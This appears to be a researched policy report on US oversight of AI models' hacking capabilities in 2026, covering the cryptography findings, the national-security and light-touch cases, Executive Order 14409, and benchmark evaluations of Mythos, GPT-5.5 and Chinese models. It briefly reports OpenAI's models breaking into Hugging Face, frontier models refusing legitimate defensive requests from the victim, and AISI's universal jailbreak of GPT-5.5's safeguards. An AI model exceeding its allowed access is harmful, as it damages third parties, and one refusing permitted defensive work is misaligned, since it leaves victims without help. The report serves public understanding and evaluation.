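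Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods, and they said the newer US quantum-resistant standards were unaffected. Both brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027. The weaknesses do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard in online finance, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Bloomingbit (2026).

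A weakness in the mathematics of an algorithm is harder to repair than a programming mistake in one product, which can be fixed with a patch. Every product that uses the algorithm has to switch to a different one, and both ends of each connection have to support the replacement. Someone who recorded encrypted messages years ago may also be able to read them once the attack is known. These are good reasons for keeping the details secret for a while.

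Besides secrecy, the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

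This request concerned a company's internal research, whereas the June request about GPT-5.6 concerned which customers could use a product. Officials now wanted to influence which questions the company's researchers could investigate, on its own computers, with models that nobody outside could use. The June order provides for early access to models and does not mention limits on research topics. A pause in research would also be harder to notice than a delayed launch, because the public would not have known about the research.

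Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but thinks no one can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others will find the same weaknesses anyway, a pause by Anthropic and OpenAI mostly delays the people who would warn the public.

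The facts partly support her premise. Two companies separately made findings of this kind, and the attack on HAWK took one researcher a total of less than three days and a sum that many governments and criminal groups could afford. But the December discoveries came from unreleased models that few others can match, so a short pause might keep further attacks out of circulation while the most exposed networks change their algorithms. How much time a pause would gain depends on how far behind other developers are, especially in China.

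The NSA's foreign intelligence work also complicates this request, since a small research team coordinating with the agency would give it early knowledge of weaknesses that outside cryptographers could not check. The request is also in tension with the NSA's other appeal that month, which urged network operators to move faster to the new algorithms, even though these have been used far less than the old ones. HAWK passed two years of human review before an AI model helped find its flaw, so the new standards need testing with AI as well. A pause would slow that testing unless the small team took it on.

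## The national-security case and the light-touch case

The officials who made these requests disagree about what the government should do about a model that is good at hacking. Some, with supporters in both parties, think the government should examine such a model before the public can use it. Others, most prominently David Sacks, favour a light-touch policy, in which developers decide when to release their models and the law punishes people who misuse them. Many officials hold parts of both views. The office of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Yet in August he told a security conference that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development, and innovation", according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

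### The national-security case

Supporters of review point to how quickly AI models have become more powerful. In May, Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model" within a month and added that "we're going to see it from the other AI companies" (Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*). Banks and software makers could have kept up with slow growth in hacking ability, but a sudden jump leaves them with defences built for weaker attackers.

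The people most at risk also have no part in the decision to release a model. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance warned AI chiefs on a call in the spring that the new models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants with attacks that local governments could not handle. A developer earns money from a release, while a town that has never bought an AI product could lose its water supply. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality, one of the standard reasons for a government to intervene in a market.

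In a May letter to the president, more than 60 Trump allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, made the same point in populist terms. They wrote that America did not become great by "allowing unelected elites to experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability" (Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*). Many of the signers were pastors, according to Gizmodo.

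Bessent's own concern began with payments. According to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026), banks had warned that advanced models could leave the Federal Reserve's payment systems vulnerable. One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 trillion on an average business day. Private alternatives could not carry all of that traffic. These figures help explain why a Treasury secretary took charge of an AI problem, though they do not show that Mythos could break into Fedwire.

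A developer can measure how well its model finds flaws, but it usually doesn't know which American networks foreign hackers have already entered or what those hackers still cannot do. During the Biden administration, Chinese groups got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese equivalent of Mythos could greatly strengthen such intrusions. In the national-security argument, a model that supplies the one skill a hostile group lacks is more dangerous than its test scores suggest, and intelligence officials are most likely to know which skill that is.

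Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, argued at a hearing in July that federal experts and the national laboratories must lead the testing. Her witness Asad Ramzanali, of Vanderbilt University, said the problem was "not commensurate with a self-certification voluntary regime" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). The argument favours some agencies over others, because CAISI's experts do not necessarily have the classified information or advanced hacking expertise found elsewhere in government (Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

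Finally, supporters of review say that if officials wait for proof of the danger, they will get it only when an attack happens. Nick Andersen, the head of CISA, told a conference in September that without quick and serious changes his listeners would have to explain to their families "how you knew the worst that could happen" and why they had not done enough (CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). Andersen was talking mainly about neglected basic security, but the reasoning also applies to model releases, because officials can end an unnecessary delay but can't undo a successful attack on a hospital.

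People who accept all of this still want different things from the government.

- Bannon told Axios that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval". Most officials who favoured testing had by then backed away from approval.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger rules, asked for "structured pre-deployment assurance" to replace voluntary oversight led by developers (ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026)).
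- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal body to examine models for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties, according to Capitol Releases.
- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want the power to shut down a finished model that proves catastrophically dangerous. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu compares this to crash-testing cars.

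Republican voters seem more open to such powers than the White House is. Kahn cites a poll in which 79% of them wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, released the poll. The second question covers only models that pose a threat, and the two sides usually disagree about whether a model does.

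Bessent's position has shifted since the spring. In September he said the government would not take over the companies' responsibility for AI. "These labs need to take responsibility for themselves," he said. "They can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He was responding mostly to talk of human extinction, but he also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. This view is compatible with wanting officials to test models first, but it puts the main duty on the developer, as Sacks does.

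### The light-touch case

Sacks left his post as White House AI and crypto czar in March but still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He accepts that the danger is real but objects to the remedies. In an interview on 8 June he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

His first worry is that voluntary review will turn into licensing. Kahn relays a Politico report that Sacks told Trump in May that vetting would in practice work as a licence and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. This is plausible, because once a programme has staff, tests and a threshold, a president needs to change only a few words to make it compulsory. OpenAI's acceptance of the limits on GPT-5.6 suggests that companies may comply even without a formal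 requirement.

Sacks's prediction soon came true. Critics said Lutnick's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 amounted to a licensing regime (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). But Sacks sided with the government in that dispute, so he does not seem to have seen the controls as the abuse he had predicted.

The second argument is that delaying releases would reduce the US lead over China. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," Sacks said in the June interview. "So really, every month counts." On those figures, the 90-day review in the May draft would have taken up a third to a half of the lead, while the 30-day review in the final order would take up a ninth to a sixth. He called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game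 changer'* (2026)).

The calculation overstates the harm of a month's review by counting it as a month lost to China. While officials test a finished model, its developer can keep training the next one. The company loses a month of sales and of learning from customers, which can matter a great deal commercially but doesn't bring a Chinese laboratory a month closer to catching up. And if Sacks is right that a 30-day review causes no delay, the argument about competition with China is a case against longer or compulsory reviews, but hardly against the one Trump signed.

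The third argument is that the skill that makes a model good at hacking also helps defenders. According to Ramkumar and colleagues, Sacks said on his podcast that Mythos was not an existential threat "as long as everyone does what they're supposed to do", meaning use AI tools to strengthen their security. A remark Cairncross made in September supports this view. He said that AI had not created new problems in this field but had brought up ones "that have been latent in this space for decades". If the flaws are already in the software, a model that finds them gives the software's owners a chance to fix them, and most owners don't get that chance while access is restricted.

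On the other side of the debate, the break-in at Hugging Face is an example of controls meant to stop attackers hindering a victim. Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats wrote in August that the company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American frontier models refused too many of its requests (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)).

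Access alone doesn't make an organisation safer, though. Experts quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* note that hospitals often have tight budgets and small security teams, and that besides access they would need tools that fit their systems and people to install them. Sacks's argument therefore depends heavily on his condition that everyone does what they are supposed to do, and the institutions Vance named are the least likely to meet it.

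The fourth argument is that the law already deals with misuse. Breaking into a computer is a federal crime whatever tool the intruder uses. According to Pringle, Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. Sacks also points to civil liability. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development that month, he told them to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He was talking about superintelligence, but the point also applies to hacking. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to be careful before release, and it knows its own model better than any official does.

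Criminal law is weakest against the attackers who worry officials most. A prosecutor in Virginia can do little about an intelligence officer in Beijing or a gang in a country that does not extradite. Suing the developer is also hard, because a victim would have to find out which model the attacker used and then persuade a court to hold its developer liable for a stranger's crime. Liability works better for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the developer's own models caused the damage.

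Cairncross also makes an argument that does not depend on trusting developers. He said in August that a set of AI regulations would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption. He was exaggerating, but regulations can quickly become outdated, as Biden's reliance on computing power as a regulatory threshold showed.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit sceptical of regulation, told Ramkumar and colleagues that an FDA approach would "upend President Trump's current pro-growth AI policy". This appeal to consistency will not persuade anyone who thinks Mythos gave the president a reason to change the policy.

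### Where the two cases differ

The table sets out each view in a fairly pure form.

| Question | National-security case | Light-touch case |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The developer, or at least it must let officials test first | Officials, who must show a real problem before restricting anything |
| What does the government regulate? | Models with dangerous abilities, whoever uses them | Harmful acts, whatever tool the attacker uses |
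| Who decides on a release? | Security agencies, or the developer after hearing from them | The developer, answerable to customers and courts |
| How much is public? | Tests and thresholds stay secret | Companies should not have to follow rules they cannot read |
| What follows from competition with China? | Repair American systems before Chinese hackers have similar models | Avoid reviews that slow American companies |

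#### The burden of proof

Sacks says he is "open to evidence" and that "if there's actually a problem, we should do something about it". Bannon would have a model stay off the market until officials approve it. A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose that a delay lowers the chance of a major attack by *p*, that such an attack would cost *L*, and that the delay itself costs *C*. The delay is worthwhile if

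*p* × *L* > *C*.

For instance, if an attack would cost $100 billion and a month's delay costs $1 billion, the delay has to lower the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. Supporters of review emphasise the size of *L*. Sacks doubts that *p* is large, and he counts a smaller lead over China and weaker defences as part of *C*. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *p* for any particular model, so in practice the rule about who must prove their case determines whether the model is delayed, as under Bannon's rule, or released, as under Sacks's.

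Lieu and Moran's proposal falls between the two cases. Officials could act only after a model had proved dangerous, but they would then have the power to shut it down. "We don't slow down how they build their models," Lieu said. The proposal could work for closed models but not for open-weight ones.

#### Capability or use

Trump's order, like Biden's, singles out models based on their capabilities. Sacks is less opposed to this than his argument from criminal law suggests. He wrote in June that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to ordinary updates such as Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). The White House's science office said overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

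A test for sudden jumps misses gradual improvement. Five successive updates that each improve a model's performance by 15% roughly double it (1.15<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.01), yet none looks like a step change. Sacks's own example illustrates the difficulty. Later that month Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that had helped to get Fable withdrawn. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem but would cover more and more models as they improve.

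#### Who decides

Supporters of review agree that the government should have a say but disagree about who within it should be in charge. Kahn cites a Washington Post report of "heated wrangling" in May, when Commerce wanted to keep its lead through CAISI and the intelligence agencies also sought the job. Under the order, agencies must consult Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, but only through the National Cyber Director, and the NSA director makes the determination. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sees a sign of political control in Wiles's role, which reads too much into it. Rosen and O'Brien quote a more practical complaint, that the order gives outside evaluators no part in the testing although government staff may not keep up with the number of new models.

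Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This fits neither case, because it gives the decision to one person who is not a security expert or the developer, and companies have no way to predict what that person will decide.

#### How much is public

There is a decent argument for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed description of what officials fear would help attackers. That argument does not justify keeping the procedure secret, such as who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how a company can object. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the review framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

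People on both sides want the government to be less secretive. Warner and his colleagues, who believe the government "cannot be passive", asked the administration for public standards and a way for companies to respond to evidence against them. Light-touch advocates have also complained about the secrecy, because it is hard for a company to refuse or contest a review whose rules it cannot see.

#### Competition with China

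Both sides start from the estimate that China is six to nine months behind, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. If the estimate is right, American banks and utilities have about that long to repair their systems before Chinese hackers have something like Mythos. Cairncross described the policy this way in September, saying the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure". Sacks sees the same months as a lead that the government should not waste.

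The two uses of the lead conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. Reviewing a finished model does little to slow research on the next one, and giving defenders early access speeds up repairs. The two uses conflict more over customers. Warner and his colleagues warned that if officials can cut off American models without notice, businesses and allies may choose Chinese models that are cheaper and more dependable. They noted that the shares of one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the Fable shutdown. That is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons, but customers do have the incentive they describe, which gives people who favour review a reason to want it to be predictable.

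Sacks may also have overestimated the lead, given how close Kimi K3 had come by July. A shorter lead strengthens both arguments, because it makes each month matter more in the race and leaves less time for repairs.

### Both arguments inside Executive Order 14409

The Congressional Research Service says Trump's June order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new way to attack. The order gives both the national-security and light-touch groups some of what they wanted.

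Under section 2, CISA must help hospitals, banks and utilities, which are almost exactly the likely victims Vance listed. But the help consists of getting better tools to defenders, which is the remedy Sacks recommends.

Section 3 is a compromise between the two cases. The benchmark of hacking ability and the NSA's final say come from the national-security case, while the limits on what follows come from the light-touch case. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the 30-day period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy at the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause against licensing, even though Hassett had talked about approving AI models the way drugs are approved.

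Section 4, on criminal enforcement, takes the light-touch view that the person who misuses a tool should answer for it.

Bessent said the result "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop. CSIS reads the shorter review as a compromise between security officials and those worried about the lead over China, and expects little practical change because the main developers already let CAISI test their models. The Council on Foreign Relations sees it as a more ambitious attempt to "engineer a cybersecurity window of opportunity" in which defenders get strong models before their adversaries do.

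CFR's reading explains the design better, because it accounts for both the early access and the sharing with trusted partners. But early access has to last long enough to be useful. Sacks valued the 30-day period because it was short, while one of the experts quoted by Rosen and O'Brien called for longer access, warning that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

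Trump's order also has no rule for the hardest case, in which the NSA concludes that a model is dangerous and the developer wants to release it anyway. Officials should be able to stop the release on the national-security view, but not on the light-touch view.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a town should bear for national economic growth, but much of it depends on four questions of fact.

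1. **How much do the models add?** If attackers can get nearly the same help from older or freely downloadable models, holding back the newest one protects few people. If a new model lets ordinary criminals do what only a handful of experts could do before, the case for review is strong even when most of its users are honest.
2. **Have attacks followed?** Sacks asks for evidence of harm, and a clear rise in successful AI-enabled attacks would provide it. Supporters of review can reply that a catastrophe may come without warning. But the longer capable models are widely available without a marked increase in damage, the lower their estimate of the danger should be.
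3. **Does delay help defenders?** A head start is useful if software makers write patches during it and hospitals and utilities install them. If the repairs stall, or if attackers get similar tools in the meantime, the delay mostly keeps a good tool away from people who could have used it.
4. **Can officials' discretion be trusted?** The national-security case assumes that officials will apply the same standard to every company, act on technical findings and stop when the danger has passed. If they use their powers to punish critics, help favoured firms or keep a useful weapon for themselves, companies could reasonably resist even a review that would make the public safer.

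## What tests show about the models' hacking ability

Companies and government institutes have mostly tested the models' hacking ability by having them work alone on real software, security puzzles and simulated networks. The results leave little doubt that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at writing exploits. It is less clear how much better it was at finding flaws, or how much it would help a particular attacker.

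### Anthropic's April report

On the day it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a technical account of its own tests, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and a final copy checked the reports and filtered out the minor ones.

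Mythos found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. Mythos found it during a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other problems. Another flaw had been in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, a related system, for 17 years. Without human help, the model also wrote an exploit for this flaw that gave an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of the server.

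Anthropic said it had found thousands of other serious flaws, but that number was partly an extrapolation. Outside contractors had checked 198 reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic sent contractors the flaws it considered most severe, so the 198 may not represent the rest. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic kept the details of unpatched ones secret, so outsiders could inspect very little of the evidence.

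Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside check, and maintainers had patched 629.

The dashboard combines all Claude models, so it doesn't show how much Mythos contributed. The firms also count real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Still, the 94% confirmation rate makes it hard to dismiss the April claims as mostly false alarms. Only under 2% of the candidates have been patched.

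The larger change was in exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. They ran the test on a stand-in for one part of Firefox, without the sandbox that normally separates web pages from the rest of the computer. An attacker using one of these exploits against an ordinary Firefox user would still have to get past that sandbox.

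In another experiment, the researchers gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Each exploit let someone with an ordinary user account take full control of the machine.

Mythos found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but, after several thousand scans, could not exploit any of them because of the system's layered defences. So on Linux it was mainly useful to an intruder who already had some access to the system.

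### The UK institute's evaluation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon provided an outside check with *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It contains the two figures that people quote most often, both of which are correct but limited in what they show.

In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests a skill in isolation.

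"The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from initial scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish, but only in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, so it didn't have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not tell from the test whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

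The lack of defenders matters a great deal in a long attack. Suppose that each step carried a 5% risk of alerting someone who would then throw the intruder out. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be

0.95<sup>32</sup> ≈ 0.19,

and a success rate of 3 in 10 would fall to about 6 in 100. The 5% is only an assumption, and a careful attacker might avoid the noisiest steps. An attacker with a cheap automated tool could also try 50 networks and expect to take over three of them.

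Mythos failed to complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial controls. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

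The research group Epoch AI says the newer version is the one Glasswing partners received on 7 April. If so, AISI's first and better-known results understated the hacking ability of the model that Anthropic was restricting.

By the time of the May test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched AISI's first results for Mythos and, unlike Mythos, was already on general release, according to The Decoder. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

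### How far ahead Mythos was

The tie with GPT-5.5 arose partly because the tests had become too easy. The Decoder notes that both models had saturated AISI's test suite, meaning they scored too close to the maximum for the results to show which was better.

Researchers released two harder tests in May. In ExploitBench, built at Carnegie Mellon University, a model receives one of 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The top score requires arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any instructions the attacker chooses. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos achieved this with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the standard setup, although one did twice in a proprietary setup.

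The other test, ExploitGym, covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. Mythos exploited 157 of them within the two-hour limit, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The testers had switched off several standard security protections, so the comparison between the models is more informative than the totals. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, but ExploitBench's creators checked its results and transcripts.

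Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Epoch fitted a trend to models released since early 2025 and found Mythos about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos therefore seems clearly ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

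*How good is Mythos?* uses public data to reach a different conclusion, that Mythos is on trend or a few weeks ahead and about level with GPT-5.5. Epoch attributes such findings to early comparisons that used an older version of Mythos and nearly saturated tests. This explanation is convincing for exploit writing, because the gap is clear on the harder benchmarks.

Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox after scanning it with Opus 4.6, then found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*.

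These numbers may overstate the improvement between models, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in usage credits. Organisations were searching much harder than before, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mozilla's comparison is less affected by this problem, since Opus 4.6 was used first and presumably left fewer easy bugs to find. Still, a fair test would give both models the same code, time and money.

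Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in the software library curl, which its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. It also raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools had. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one, but the result suggests that earlier tools had already found most of what Mythos could find there.

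Epoch concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That would still be valuable, because people have to check every report.

### Cheaper models and the same flaws

Other researchers tried to reproduce Anthropic's examples with models that anyone could use. The best-known attempt came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, the part of FreeBSD containing the 17-year-old flaw. All eight found it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked out the full chain of reasoning. Another labeled the code secure.

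Fort had already done a large part of the work by picking out the right function from a huge codebase and explaining what it did. The models also raised false alarms. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of them the patched version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. When Fort repeated this test three times on each of six models, only one recognised the patch every time.

False alarms matter more when a model scans a whole system. If ten of a system's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw, a model that catches all ten but also flags 5% of the sound functions produces about 500 false alarms, and only about one in 51 of its reports identifies a real flaw.

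Fort accepts that the experiments do not show cheap models finding and exploiting flaws from start to finish. He argues that a well-designed system can choose where a model looks and filter out its mistakes, which makes the choice of model less important. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, offers better evidence for this. A simple scanner went through an entire codebase without hand-picked excerpts, and small models still repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE also reports new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed.

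Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test of two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Vidoc ran each model three times per flaw, telling it which file to examine but letting it decide how to divide up the file.

| Flaw | Fort's eight cheap models | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD file-sharing server | All eight found it | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
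| OpenBSD connection handling | One gave the full explanation | Found in 0 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan, a cryptography library | Not tested | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg, a video library | Not tested | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL, a cryptography library | Not tested | Partial | Partial |

Vidoc also sells security tools, so it too benefits if customers believe that the system around the model matters most. But that interest can't easily explain Opus 4.6's three successes out of five. At least some of the flaws Anthropic chose to showcase were within reach of a public model released two months earlier.

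Vidoc did not try to write exploits, and Fort only asked models how they would go about it. The closest public comparison concerns the FreeBSD flaw. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a sceptical blog post, points out that on 29 March, before the Mythos announcement, another company had published an exploit for the flaw made using Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but say that Opus needed human guidance and Mythos did not. That difference matters for policy because a model that needs expert guidance mostly helps experts.

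The replications therefore weaken the case for restricting Mythos to stop attackers from finding flaws, but they provide little evidence against its lead in automated exploit writing.

### American and Chinese models

CAISI's tests are useful for comparing developers because CAISI runs their models on the same tasks. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V3.1 trailed the best American model most in software engineering and hacking. Later that year, it found only a modest improvement in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the American frontier across all subjects, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

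The gap in hacking ability then narrowed. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, about four months after Opus 4.6 was released. CAISI published the assessment in July, despite the reported June order to stop publishing model evaluations.

The table gives CAISI's scores in per cent. ExploitBench measures how far a model got through the stages of building an exploit, and CTF-Archive measures the share of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges it solved.

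| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos clearly leads in exploit writing. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the challenges, though within the margin of error. Whether a model counts as "Mythos-level" therefore depends on which test an official chooses.

CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, for these tests, so an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would get less help than the models gave in testing. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but in ten test tasks it never refused to work on an exploit, and anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals. A criminal may find a weaker model that always cooperates more useful than a stronger one that keeps blocking requests.

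Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together. Despite its strong general ability, it was well behind the leading models in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

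Kimi K3 nevertheless completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI had reported the first completion by any model three months earlier. Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3. The simulated network still had no active defenders.

The best American models were by then completing the simulation in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. That may reflect a fairly small improvement in reliability at each step, since small gains per step can quickly make an unreliable tool dependable. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of them to finish 3 attempts in 10, and at about 99% to finish 7 in 10.

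These scores describe models from the spring and summer. More capable models have followed, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what models could do by the end of the year. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, from June, was far better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. In one test of complete attacks, which Epoch cites, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Cheaper models had also improved dramatically by August, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026). On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching vulnerabilities, and said it performed better than its predecessors (CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026)).

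### From scores to uplift

Uplift compares the same person in two situations:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with existing tools.

Suppose a new model raises an expert team's chance of breaking into a company from 60% to 65%, and a beginner's from 1% to 20%. The uplift is 5 percentage points for the team and 19 for the beginner, even though the model and its benchmark score are the same. The danger to the public also depends on how many expert teams and beginners want to attack.

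A controlled study could measure uplift directly. Researchers would randomly assign people of similar skill to use the new model, an older model or ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group broke into the same targets. The evaluations described above did not make this comparison because the models worked alone.

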